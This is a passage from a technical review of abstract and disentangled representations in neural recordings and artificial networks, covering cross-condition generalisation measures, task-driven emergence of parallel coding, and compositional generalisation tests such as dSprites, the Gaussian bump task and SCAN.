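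The readout scored 0.73 for the prey the patient chose and 0.32 for the unchosen prey. A score of 0.32 means it was wrong 68 per cent of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right that often. The direction that encoded left and right for the avatar was roughly reversed for the unchosen prey, as in the earlier example where a strong interaction made the parallelism score negative.

Chericoni and colleagues treat both results as generalisation because both differ reliably from chance. However, a downstream neuron with fixed weights could use the signal for the chosen prey directly but would consistently put the unchosen prey on the wrong side. To correct this, another mechanism would have to detect which prey the signal refers to and reverse the answer for the unchosen one.

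A readout trained on where the patient was looking scored 0.79 for the avatar's position. The patients usually looked at their avatar or at the prey they were chasing, so gaze and position were correlated. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the two, and found that adding gaze hardly changed how well the model predicted neural activity from the other positions. The study did not test whether patients transferred what they learned about one agent to another, so it shows a geometry that could support such transfer but does not link it to behaviour.

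Scores below chance also arise in the hidden-context tasks, because the correct action reverses between contexts. If the hippocampus represents a pair of pictures in the same way in both contexts, a readout for the correct button, trained in one context, learns to identify the pair and gives the wrong answer in the other context. Courellis points out that a high CCGP for the pair therefore forces a CCGP below chance for the response, and that a high CCGP for the response forces one below chance for the pair. The patients showed the first pattern and the monkeys the second, so the two species represented different variables abstractly in very similar tasks.

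### Pooled neurons and many comparisons

Most of these results come from pooled populations, in which researchers combine neurons recorded in different sessions, and often in different individuals, as if they had been active together. This lets them analyse hundreds of neurons, but it discards most of the noise that neurons share on a given trial. If a readout averages 180 neurons whose noise has a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the noise in the average is about three times as large as it would be with independent neurons. A readout in the brain could therefore perform worse than the published accuracy suggests, although correlated noise does little harm when it lies outside the readout's direction.

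Pooling can also hide differences between individuals. If the context directions for two images are parallel in one monkey and orthogonal in another, and both monkeys contribute equally, the pooled parallelism score is 0.5, which describes neither animal. This is less of a concern for Bernardi and colleagues, who report qualitatively similar results in their two monkeys. But their study, like those of Wójcik and colleagues and Tafazoli and colleagues, used only two animals, which is too few to show how much the geometry varies with ability. The comparison of patients before and after instruction used groups of three, four and five.

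Bernardi and colleagues tested 35 splits in each area and marked the range within two standard deviations of chance for each split. If the splits were independent, one or two per area would fall outside this range by luck. The results for context, reward and action are less likely to be due to luck than the rest, because the task was designed around those three variables.

In the patients, the CCGP for context in the hippocampus differed from chance with p = 0.02. A simple correction for testing six brain areas would raise this to 0.12. The parallelism score for context would easily remain significant after such a correction, so the evidence for an abstract hippocampal code comes more from the average directions than from how well a readout transfers from trial to trial.

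### Silencing an area or changing its geometry

The links between geometry and behaviour described so far are all correlations. Switching off neurons can show what a brain area contributes, and Guyoton, Matteucci and colleagues (2025) used this method to study a clear case of generalisation in *Cortical circuits for cross-modal generalization*. They trained mice in the dark to lick when a device moved an upper whisker, and not when it moved a lower one. They then replaced the whisker stimuli with small moving squares, high or low in the mouse's field of view.

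When the rewarded position stayed the same, the mice performed as well in the first visual session as in the last session with touch, but their performance fell to chance or below when it reversed. Mice that had first learned to distinguish two tones, which had no obvious spatial relation to the squares, started at chance and improved over the next few sessions. The mice had therefore transferred a rule about position, not just the habit of licking for one stimulus and waiting for the other.

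Several areas of the mouse cortex contain roughly aligned maps of vertical position for touch and vision. Guyoton and colleagues found these maps in mice that had never learned the task, so the shared organisation could have been available before the transfer between touch and vision. They silenced areas one at a time and found a single area that was necessary for this transfer.

This result shows that transfer depends on the area, but not that it depends on parallel coding within the area. In the square, the first unit could encode position (+1 for high, −1 for low) and the second could encode the sense (+1 for touch, −1 for vision). Silencing all the units would move the four conditions to the same point, (0, 0, 0), and the same would happen if the conditions formed a tetrahedron. In both cases the area would no longer carry any information, so we cannot tell from a loss of transfer which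 geometry it had before.

The rotation test proposed earlier would avoid this problem. The experimenter would rotate only the visual conditions and leave the two touch conditions alone. The high visual stimulus moves from (1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1) and the low one from (−1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, −1), so the distance between them is still 2. A readout with weights (1, 0, 1) still separates high from low for both senses, so position remains decodable. But a readout trained only on touch has weights along (1, 0, 0) and gives both visual stimuli a score of 0, so CCGP is at chance. If transfer were lost but visual discrimination were not, that would be evidence that the geometry itself matters.

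None of the recording studies discussed here made this kind of change in a living brain. Osako and colleagues silenced the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex at different moments in their task, which impaired performance in most cases, but this again removed activity regardless of its format. They silenced separate functional groups of neurons only in simulated networks. Doing so in a brain would remove information as well as change the geometry, unless the remaining neurons still encoded every variable equally well.

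## Whether training on tasks produces the structure by itself

The recordings link parallel coding directions to good performance, but the same training may produce both. How serious this problem is depends on how readily ordinary training produces the structure. Knowing which kinds of training don't produce it is just as useful, because experimenters can use them to vary geometry independently of performance.

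Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden geometries, so correct behaviour alone cannot explain the parallel arrangement. Something else about training must produce it.

### What unlabelled data leave open

β-VAE and its successors look for the underlying variables without any labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no such method can succeed on arbitrary data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose two or more independent variables generate a set of images. The theorem states that there are infinitely many ways to transform these variables so that each new variable depends on all the old ones, while their joint distribution stays exactly the same.

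Two independent, normally distributed variables x and y of equal variance illustrate the idea of the proof. Their values form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2, which are again independent and normal, although each depends on both x and y. A generator that starts from the new pair and first undoes the rotation produces the same images. An algorithm given only the images can't determine which pair is the true one, and whichever it recovers is entangled with respect to the other. For variables with other distributions, one can stretch each separately until it is normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching.

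Rotating the round cloud still leaves each variable with its own direction, so this example rules out only strict disentanglement. Rotating each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre rules out the loose kind too. The distribution again stays the same, but a straight line along x becomes a spiral, so a linear readout for x that works in one region fails in another.

Real images may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained more than 12,000 models, applying six methods to seven image data sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good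 runs without labels.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, though the models had not reliably become disentangled. The abstract makes the slightly more cautious claim that greater disentanglement does not "necessarily" bring this benefit.

### How many tasks it takes

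Training labels can determine which variables a network represents abstractly. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each to report the parity and magnitude of digits. These are only two of the 35 ways to split eight digits into two equal groups, and they are no more apparent in the images than the other splits, yet only they became abstract in the second hidden layer. The other splits could still be decoded, so the network had kept the information needed for other tasks.

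Bernardi and colleagues also trained networks by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of their monkeys' task. The representation of the hidden context in the last layer became abstract in a considerable fraction of runs, but the geometry varied a lot between runs.

Johnston and Fusi varied the number of flat-boundary tasks that their network learned from stimuli with five variables. Abstraction emerged as the number of tasks passed the number of variables. With eight tasks, a new classifier trained on half of the stimulus range was more than 90 per cent correct on the other half. In a stricter test, a linear readout predicted a variable's actual value in the untrained half, and with nine tasks it explained more than 80 per cent of the variance (r² above 0.8).

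Less convenient training raised these numbers only moderately:

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for 90% classifier transfer | Tasks needed for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Categories of unequal size | 9 | 9 |
| Each example labelled for one task only | 11 | 14 |
| Each task covers only part of the stimulus range | 14 | 14 |

The number of variables matters because the last hidden layer has to supply every answer through a weighted sum. Ten tasks, each defined by a random boundary in a five-variable space, have correlated answers that vary mainly along about five dimensions. Training strengthens a component of the hidden activity with the same number of dimensions. With three tasks, that component has only about three dimensions and can't represent all five variables. In general, the component has about as many dimensions as there are tasks or variables, whichever is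 fewer, and this approximation improves as the number of variables grows.

The same networks developed abstract representations when Johnston and Fusi trained them with reinforcement learning instead of correct labels, again with about ten tasks. The networks were less successful with inputs so tangled that a linear readout performed poorly even when trained on the whole range. New classifiers still transferred, but readouts of the variables' values did not. An expansion into many dimensions, which makes the categories linearly separable, may therefore have to come before the abstract stage.

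### What noise adds

A yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of a boundary a stimulus lies, so it isn't obvious why a network should keep track of the stimulus's distance from the boundary. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, explain this by the network's uncertainty about the stimulus. Their networks receive a series of noisy observations of a point and must classify it with respect to several boundaries. The best possible output for each boundary is the probability that the point lies on its positive side, and this probability depends on the point's distance from the boundary.

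Suppose the variables are u and v, the two tasks are to decide whether u is positive and whether u + v is positive, and the evidence so far locates the point with a standard error of 0.1. An output of 84 per cent for the first task means that the estimate of u is one standard error above the boundary, so u is about 0.1. An output of 50 per cent for the second task means that the estimate is on the boundary, so u + v is about 0 and v is about −0.1. The two probabilities together therefore reveal both variables. Without noise, the outputs would be 0 or 1 and would contain no information about distance from the boundaries.

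The general theorem covers any system that outputs the correct probabilities. If there is noise and the task boundaries are oriented differently enough to involve every variable independently, the system's internal state must contain the best estimate of all the variables. The condition on the boundaries requires at least as many tasks as variables. When the outputs are sigmoid functions of weighted sums, as in most classifiers, a linear readout can extract this estimate almost exactly.

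The theorem guarantees only that a suitable linear readout exists. The tetrahedron also allows a linear readout to recover both variables exactly, although its CCGP is at chance. An experiment is needed to test whether a learner would find such a readout from part of the data.

Vafidis and colleagues ran that experiment with recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back from one moment to the next. They trained linear decoders on three quarters of a two-variable space and tested them on the remaining quarter. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for decoders trained on the whole space. More noise during training improved transfer but made the networks slightly less accurate on the training tasks.

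The number of tasks needed depended on the architecture. In recurrent networks, the directions for different variables became orthogonal only when there were many more tasks than variables. Transformers built like the language model GPT-2 needed only about as many tasks as variables. In both kinds of network, single units responded to several variables, as neurons in the recordings do.

### The best solution under a weight penalty

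Wang and colleagues go further and prove that, for one class of networks, every optimal solution is perfectly abstract. The inputs pass through one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), and a linear output layer reports d binary variables as +1 or −1. Training minimises

loss = squared error + λ1 × (sum of squared first-layer weights and biases) + λ2 × (sum of squared output weights)

The last two terms are the weight penalty. The theorem has four further conditions:

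- The required outputs are the variables themselves, and not combinations such as XOR.
- Every combination of values has the same number of examples.
- The inputs are either whitened, so that different inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, or target-aligned, so that they vary at least as much along the directions that match the outputs as along any others.
- The hidden layer has at least 2d units.

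The proof replaces the weights with a description of how the hidden units respond to all the inputs. In terms of the distribution of these response patterns, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any solution that meets the conditions for an optimum is a global one. All such solutions have the same kernel, the matrix of dot products between the hidden activity for each pair of inputs:

K = β(d·J + YᵀY)

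Here J is a matrix of ones, Y contains the correct outputs, and β is a positive number that depends on the penalties and the inputs. Each entry of YᵀY is the number of variables on which two inputs agree minus the number on which they differ. Adding d gives twice the number of agreements, so

K(i, j) = 2β × (number of variables on which inputs i and j agree)

With shape and colour, the dot product is 4β for two inputs from the same condition, 2β if they share one value and 0 if they share neither. The parallelism score follows from these three numbers. Writing RT for red triangle, BC for blue circle and so on:

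d(red) · d(blue) = K(RT, BT) − K(RT, BC) − K(RC, BT) + K(RC, BC) = 2β − 0 − 0 + 2β = 4β

|d(red)|² = K(RT, RT) + K(RC, RC) − 2K(RT, RC) = 4β + 4β − 4β = 4β

The squared length of d(blue) is also 4β, so the cosine is 4β/4β = 1. The strength of the penalty affects only the size of the representation, unless the penalty is so strong that the activity vanishes.

Four hidden units can produce this kernel, one each for triangles, circles, red objects and blue objects. A unit for the product of shape and colour would require extra weight without improving the outputs, so the penalty discourages it. Without the penalty, the network could include this interaction and still behave correctly.

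The theorem fits the recordings less well at the level of single neurons. In the ReLU solution, each hidden unit responds to one variable, but Bernardi and colleagues rarely found such neurons. ReLUs favour specialisation because mixing the two variables in one unit can create an interaction between them. For example, a unit that receives s + c outputs 2 for red triangles and 0 for everything else, because the ReLU cuts off the negative value. This output equals (1 + s + c + sc)/2, which contains the interaction term sc. A large bias could prevent the cut-off, but the penalty discourages large biases.

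Wang and colleagues show that the population geometry is also abstract in very wide networks with activation functions such as tanh, which treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically. Units in those networks can mix variables freely. However, neurons can't have negative firing rates, so in this respect they are more like ReLUs than tanh units. Wang and colleagues suggest that response functions vary between brain regions, and that this may explain why selectivity varies too.

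The theorem's solution also differs from what the digit network of Bernardi and colleagues learned. The solution places all inputs with the same outputs at a single point, so a readout could not separate 1 from 3, which are both odd and small. In the trained network, every split of the digits remained decodable. Digit images don't exactly meet the theorem's conditions, and ordinary training may not reach a global optimum. For networks with more hidden layers, Wang and colleagues prove only that the abstract solution is a local minimum, so a better solution may exist.

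### How the directions align during training

Yang and colleagues follow the geometry through training, which shows how a network might come to be more or less abstract than its final state. In their linear network, shape and the shape–colour interaction each account for a certain amount of the hidden activity. If q is the strength of one of these components, x its strength in the inputs and y its strength in the targets, then

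dq/dt = 2γxy·q / (1 + γq)²

where γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is weaker. The equation assumes that the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones.

Late in training, γq is large and q² grows in proportion to xy. The ratio of interaction to shape in the hidden layer therefore approaches √(νx·νy), where νx and νy are the same ratio in the inputs and the targets. The final parallelism score is then (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)), the law given in the discussion of common causes. For νx = 0.39 and νy = 0.08, the square root is 0.177 and the final score is 0.70, which is between the scores of the inputs (0.44) and the targets (0.85).

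Early in training, γq is small and each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to xy. In the same example, the interaction grows at only 3 per cent of the rate of shape. If the two start with equal strength, the score starts at 0. By the time shape has grown a thousandfold, the interaction has grown by about 24 per cent and the score has risen to 0.998. The interaction catches up only after the growth of shape has slowed, and the score then falls towards 0.70.

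Smaller initial weights lengthen the exponential phase and bring the parallelism score closer to 1. The score can stay near 1 for so long that the near-perfect structure looks permanent in a training run of fixed length. With large initial weights, the score never rises above its final value. A high parallelism score in a trained network may therefore reflect the initial weights and when training stopped, as well as the task.

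Depth shifts the result from the inputs towards the targets. With L hidden layers, the final ratio of interaction to shape in the last hidden layer is νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1)). For the same inputs and targets as before:

| Hidden layers | Final parallelism score in the last one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.83 |
| Limit for very deep networks | 0.85 |

Depth therefore helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. Within a network, the score moves layer by layer from the inputs' score towards the last layer's. Yang and colleagues found the same trends in small networks that classified images of coloured cubes and spheres. The last layer was more abstract in deeper networks, later layers were more abstract than earlier ones, and larger initial weights lowered the highest score reached during training.

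Nonlinearities can weaken the structure. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, ReLUs and a sigmoid-like function cannot increase the size of the parallelism score. For example, if the sums entering a very wide ReLU layer form a perfect square centred on zero, the score falls from 1 to 0.47 in the layer's output. In line with this, bypassing a nonlinearity in the pretrained models DINOv3 and Gemma 4 raised or preserved the score.

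This result and the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which the output of a ReLU layer has a score of 1, seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions about the hidden units. Yang and colleagues assume that the summed inputs to the units are normally distributed across the layer, so most units mix variables and the ReLU creates interactions. In the optimal solution of Wang and colleagues, each unit responds to one variable and its summed input is zero for the value it does not respond to, so the ReLU leaves the input unchanged.

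The theories give the same limit beyond which ReLU networks begin to fail. For two variables, the condition that inputs be target-aligned means the interaction is no stronger than shape or colour (νx ≤ 1). Yang and colleagues find the same limit when the targets are separate labels for shape and colour. The tetrahedron (s, c, sc) lies exactly at this limit, so training can still make its representation perfectly abstract.

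With inputs (s, c, 2sc), νx is 4 and the inputs' parallelism score is −0.6. A linear network would raise it to 1. In a very wide ReLU network, the score of the sums entering the hidden units would end at about −0.08, even though the labels contain no interaction. As the interaction in the inputs grows, the score approaches −1.

### From V4 to inferotemporal cortex

If depth has the same effect in the brain, later visual areas should be more abstract than earlier ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing published recordings from two macaques in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, and inferotemporal cortex (IT), a later stage. They chose four object categories that differ in two variables. Boats and tables are artificial, fruits and animals are natural, and only tables and animals have limbs or legs. They repeatedly drew 88 of the 168 IT sites to match the number in V4.

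The parallelism score was higher in IT by 0.68 for both variables. Readouts trained on one pair of categories and tested on the other showed the same ordering:

| Variable | Transfer accuracy in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs or legs | 37% | 60% |
| Natural or artificial | 39% | 66% |

Chance is 50 per cent, so transfer in IT was modest and readouts in V4 were below chance. The result fits the depth law, but V4 and IT differ in many ways besides their distance from the eye. With only four categories, an accidental visual resemblance between two of them could also affect both variables at once. Because the comparison is between areas, it cannot show that learning tasks produced the difference. Showing that would require recordings from the same area before and after training.

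### When the structure should not appear

These theories also predict when training will fail to produce abstract representations, such as when the tasks ignore the variables. When Johnston and Fusi trained networks only on tasks with randomly labelled chambers, the networks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the original variables. The answers to one such task are almost unrelated to the answers to another, so the tasks share no small set of dimensions for training to strengthen.

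A minority of tasks that follow the variables can be enough to keep a representation abstract. Networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries stayed strongly abstract even when they also learned more than 45 random chamber tasks. All 15 tasks used the same variables, while each chamber task added a smaller nonlinear component of its own. The resulting geometry resembles the bent square and suggests that a mixture of ordinary and unusual tasks could produce the compromise that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys.

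Abstraction should also fail when combinations of variables matter as much as single variables. If the inputs form a tetrahedron and a linear network has to report shape, colour and their XOR with equal weight, then νx and νy are both 1 and the final parallelism score is 0. Training reproduces the tetrahedron because the three variables are equally useful. An animal whose tasks were equally varied should develop the high-dimensional representation that supporters of mixing recommend, through the same process that produces a square in other animals.

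Johnston and Fusi predict that if stimuli vary in five ways but an animal's tasks depend on only three, those three should become strongly abstract and the other two should not, even if neurons still encode all five. Researchers could test this directly, and if all five became equally abstract, the tasks could not explain the abstraction.

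## Whether a disentangled representation is enough for generalisation to new combinations

Researchers can encourage a network to represent variables separately, or supply the separate variables directly, and then test the network on combinations that were not in its training data. If separate variables are sufficient, the network should generalise to these new combinations.

Many of these experiments use autoencoders such as β-VAE, in which an encoder turns an image into latent values and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Given a new combination, such as a blue triangle, the encoder may produce the wrong latent values, or the decoder may produce the wrong image from the right values. The geometric argument for transfer doesn't rule out either failure, because it assumes that the blue triangle's representation is already at the fourth corner of the square and that only a linear readout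 follows.

### Squares on the right-hand side

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, used two standard sets of artificial images. Each image in dSprites shows one white shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. 3DShapes contains coloured scenes of an object in a room. The researchers withheld images from training in three ways:

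- **One combination of all the variables.** In dSprites, they divided each variable into three bins, which gives 243 combinations, and withheld one of them: ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom right corner.
- **A range of combinations.** They withheld every square in the right half of the image, whatever its size, rotation or height. Squares still appeared on the left, and other shapes on the right.
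- **New values.** They withheld every shape in the right half, so the network had to extrapolate to unfamiliar positions.

They scored disentanglement by using the latent values to predict the true variables. The score is high when each latent unit helps to predict only one variable, so it measures disentanglement in the strict sense. Their models, which included β-VAEs, had a wide range of scores. All of them could reconstruct the missing ellipses but failed the other two tests, whatever their score. The more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right position, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

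Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true values of the variables. It still couldn't draw the missing squares, so at least part of the problem lay in the decoder.

Reconstructing an image may give a network little reason to treat the variables separately. In a further experiment, the network therefore had to change one property of an image to match a second image. The pattern was the same (error is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better):

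| Withheld images | Disentanglement score | Error on trained images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the variables | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| New values | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

Success on the easiest test is weak evidence of recombination because the training set contained ellipses in the same corner at slightly different sizes and rotations, so a network could succeed by interpolating between similar images. The entangled models also passed this test.

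### When the encoder misplaces a new combination

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the encoder. They reused the task of changing one property, which produced models whose latent values closely matched the true variables, typically scoring above 0.95. They again withheld squares on the right of dSprites images. In 3DShapes they withheld pill-shaped objects in half of the colours, and in MPI3D, which shows objects on a robot arm, cylinders over half of the vertical range.

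The encoder arranged the trained combinations neatly but shifted the withheld ones towards the positions of familiar combinations. This also happened when the researchers trained the encoder alone to output the true values. In another experiment, they trained a decoder on all the images, froze it, and retrained only the encoder on the restricted set, but the encoder still failed on the withheld combinations.

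A high disentanglement score doesn't rule this out. Suppose, for example, that a network has seen red triangles, red circles and blue circles, and places them exactly at the corners (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the square. These three points don't determine where it will put its first blue triangle. If it puts it at (−0.8, −1), next to the blue circle, a perfect shape readout will classify it as a circle.

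Models did succeed with some withheld ranges. In 3DShapes, they could reconstruct new pairings of floor colour and wall colour, and the encoder placed them correctly. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn about each separately, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. Montero and colleagues concluded that success depends on whether the withheld variables interact in the image. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examines a related explanation, that these models do not divide an image into its parts.

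A model with a decoder designed to handle position could generalise to circles in the middle of the image when the training images contained only circles, none of them in the middle. It failed when the training images contained triangles and squares, and only squares were missing from the middle.

The problem also occurs in models other than autoencoders. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models with 17 methods, including ordinary supervised learning. The models had to predict the variables that determined each image. One test used new combinations of values seen in training, while others used new values inside or outside the training range.

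Accuracy on photographs from MPI3D, the most realistic data, fell sharply on all of these tests compared with a random split. New combinations reduced accuracy only slightly on a set of generated faces, and models largely generalised to them in 3DShapes. For values beyond the training range, predictions moved towards the training average, so a model would predict that an unusually large object was closer to average size. If only one variable had a new value, models still predicted the others fairly accurately.

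Schott and colleagues also replaced the encoder's output with the true variables and trained a small network to read them out. The network explained more than 99 per cent of the variance on every test, even for values outside the training range. It only had to copy its input, whereas the decoder of Montero and colleagues had to draw a shape at a position. Even with the right representation, whether a later stage succeeds can depend on what it has to compute.

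Among methods designed to disentangle, the disentanglement score correlated with accuracy at 0.63. But these methods did no better overall than supervised learning, so the score may partly indicate which encoders worked well.

### Novelty for the readout and novelty for the encoder

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, separated the two kinds of novelty. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images of a robot finger and a coloured cube, which vary in seven ways. Of the models that learned from pairs of images differing in only one of these ways, 29 per cent scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure of disentanglement.

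The researchers then trained predictors to estimate variables such as the cube's position from the latent values. They trained the predictors on images with some cube colours and tested them on images with others. When the encoder had seen all the colours, more disentangled models gave smaller errors. This relationship was strong for predictors built from decision trees and mild for small neural networks. Decision trees split on one latent unit at a time, so they benefit from strict disentanglement in a way that a linear readout does not.

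When the test colours were also new to the encoder, the relationship was weaker, and for photographs of a real robot it was minor at best. Adding noise to the training images improved results in both cases but made no difference when the encoder had already seen the colours. One would expect this if the encoder was limiting generalisation.

The test with familiar colours resembles CCGP, in which a condition is new only to the readout. Disentanglement helped most in this test, which is also the case the geometric argument covers. The unfamiliar colours were new values, not new combinations of familiar ones, so the weaker result doesn't show how the encoder would handle a familiar colour in a new position.

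### Drawing a bump from two coordinates

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained simple models on top of learned representations and found that good disentanglement did not guarantee better results on new combinations. But because the representations were learned, imperfect disentanglement could explain this result. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, ruled out this explanation by using perfectly disentangled inputs.

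Their network receives two coordinates, x and y, and must draw an image of N by N pixels containing one blurred spot, a Gaussian bump, centred at that point. If σ is the width of the bump, the brightness of the pixel in column i and row j is

exp(−(i − x)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(j − y)² / 2σ²)

The training set leaves out all bumps centred in a large square in the middle of the image, or in a square of the same size in one corner. Every value of x and every value of y still occurs in training, so this is a test of new combinations.

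Liang and colleagues used separate input units for x and y, and tried three codes. Each position had its own unit, or activated a small group of neighbouring units, or each coordinate had a single unit that became more active as the coordinate increased. The network failed to generalise with all three codes, whether or not its layers were convolutional. It could sometimes draw bumps just inside the missing region, where they overlapped with trained ones, but further in it drew several bumps at once.

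In effect, the network produced these extra bumps by overlaying memorised images that shared one coordinate with the request. Its output for a new pair (x, y) was close to the sum of two other outputs, one for the requested x with the y input averaged over the training set, and one for the requested y with the x input averaged.

Liang and colleagues describe this with a similarity measure between two inputs:

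K = κx + κy − κx·κy

Here κx is 1 if the inputs have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κy is defined the same way for y. K is therefore 1 if either coordinate matches, but drawing a bump requires both. The similarities between the network's images broadly followed this pattern.

The failure fits Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, in which a fixed, separated representation allows only additive answers on new pairs. Such a model can add an image for x to an image for y, but the brightness formula multiplies them. The bump task therefore violates a condition of the geometric argument, that the answer depends simply on the encoded variables. Liang and colleagues' result refutes the broad claim that separate variables are enough whatever the later stages have to compute, but it does not count against the narrower claim about linear readouts.

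### How later layers mix the variables again

Liang and colleagues also measured how well each layer kept the coordinates apart. Let u be the change in a layer's activity for a small step in x, and v the change for a small step in y. Their score is

factorisation = 1 − |u · v| / (|u|² + |v|²)

The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles, and falls to 0.5 when they are equally large and lie along the same line. Both the score and the accuracy of linear readouts for x and y declined with depth. The layers also stretched and compressed the space of positions unevenly, especially around the missing region. In networks with two input units, the score fell more sharply when there were few layers, perhaps because each layer then had to do more of the expansion from two numbers to a whole image.

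However, some mixing is necessary. Moving a bump to the right changes one set of pixels near the top of the image and a different set near the bottom. In correct images, the parallelism score for x is therefore close to 0 when the two heights are far apart. Any network that draws bumps correctly must turn parallel input directions into nearly orthogonal output directions.

The task does not require the factorisation score to fall, because the score compares a step in x with a step in y from the same position. For a round bump away from the edges, the changes produced by these two steps are at right angles. The network failed because it learned how to combine x and y for the pairs in its training set, but not by a rule that applied to other pairs.

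### Stripes as building blocks

Two remedies worked, and both made the network represent each coordinate separately in pixel space before combining them. In the simpler one, Liang and colleagues added 2N images of stripes to the training set. For each value of x, they added a vertical stripe at that position and set the y input to −1 to mark it as absent. They did the same for y with horizontal stripes.

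A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when it received a new pair of coordinates. When the researchers added a few bumps to the training data, all outside the missing region, the network also learned to draw proper bumps inside it. Units in the first layer responded in stripes, and those in later layers to small spots.

A simple calculation can turn two crossing stripes into a bump. If each stripe has brightness 1, their sum is 2 where they cross and 1 elsewhere along them. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. The same operation works at every pixel, so a network that learns it in one part of the image can use it in another.

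Adding stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. With bumps alone, the number of images the network needed to place 90 per cent of the bumps correctly grew roughly as N³. With stripes added, it needed about 2N stripes and 7N bumps. Doubling the width of the image therefore multiplies the number of images needed by about eight with bumps alone, but only by about two with both.

The other remedy changed the network so that it learned an N by N image for each value of x and each value of y. To keep these images simple, one penalty discouraged high rank (many different row and column patterns) and another discouraged variation within each pattern. The network learned stripe-like images without any stripes in the training data, and could then draw bumps in a missing corner.

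The penalty on rank helped only marginally by itself, probably because a bump and a stripe both have rank one: each is a single row pattern multiplied by a single column pattern. The penalty on variation helped much more but increased the error on trained positions, and using both penalties gave the best results.

The stripes may help for a reason other than separating the coordinates. If the missing region is much wider than a bump, the pixels at its centre are dark in every training image that contains only a bump. The vertical and horizontal stripes cross the region and light up those pixels, so the network has to learn outputs that it would otherwise never have had to produce. The penalties worked without such images, so they are better evidence that separation itself helps, although they build in a preference that happens to suit this task. Liang and colleagues do not claim that either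 remedy will work everywhere.

### Learning to "jump twice"

The strongest result in favour of separation comes from SCAN, a language task in which a network must translate simple commands into actions, so that "run twice" becomes RUN RUN. In the "jump" split, the word "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself (*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, 2025), and the test consists of all the commands that combine it with other words. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports 14,670 training examples and 7,706 test examples.

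Ordinary networks do badly on this split. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains that the training data are compatible with a language in which "jump twice" is not a valid command. Its network, which separates words' grammatical roles from their meanings, did substantially better than other recurrent networks. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* likewise uses separate vectors for the action and the function of words.

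*When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports 99.2 per cent accuracy on the "jump" split for a recurrent network with separated variables, against 38.3 per cent for a matched network without them. Both had four support examples, which are labelled and help a learner adapt to a new condition. The paper attributes ordinary networks' failures to their representations rather than to gaps in the training data. When the hidden state mixes the action with the relation that governs it, the decoder can rely on coincidences in the training set that don't hold for new commands.

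The paper supports this with a bound on the error for new combinations. The bound includes a penalty for the mutual information between the part of the hidden state that encodes actions and the part that encodes relations, which measures how much one part reveals about the other.

An upper bound limits how large the error can be, so reducing the penalty strengthens the guarantee. But a network with a large penalty may still generalise, and reducing the penalty may leave a weak guarantee if other terms in the bound are large.

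The choice of training data can also create mutual information. Suppose a representation forms a perfect square, but the training set contains only red triangles, red circles and blue circles, in equal numbers. Every blue object is then a circle, and the mutual information between the two coordinates is 0.25 bits. No representation that fully preserves both variables can reduce the penalty to zero on such data, so it is hard to tell whether a nonzero penalty comes from a gap in the data or a fault in the representation.

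The comparison of 99.2 with 38.3 per cent does not isolate separation either, because the successful system differed from the baseline in three ways:

- It divided the hidden state into separate parts.
- It received additional training signals from auxiliary classification tasks.
- At test time, it used a grammar to break commands into smaller pieces.

The third difference could account for much of the gain. If the grammar reduces "jump twice" to a familiar action and a familiar instruction to repeat it, the phrase may no longer be a new combination for the network. A fairer baseline would have the same auxiliary tasks and grammar but an undivided hidden state. Testing the divided network without the grammar would show how much separation helps on its own.

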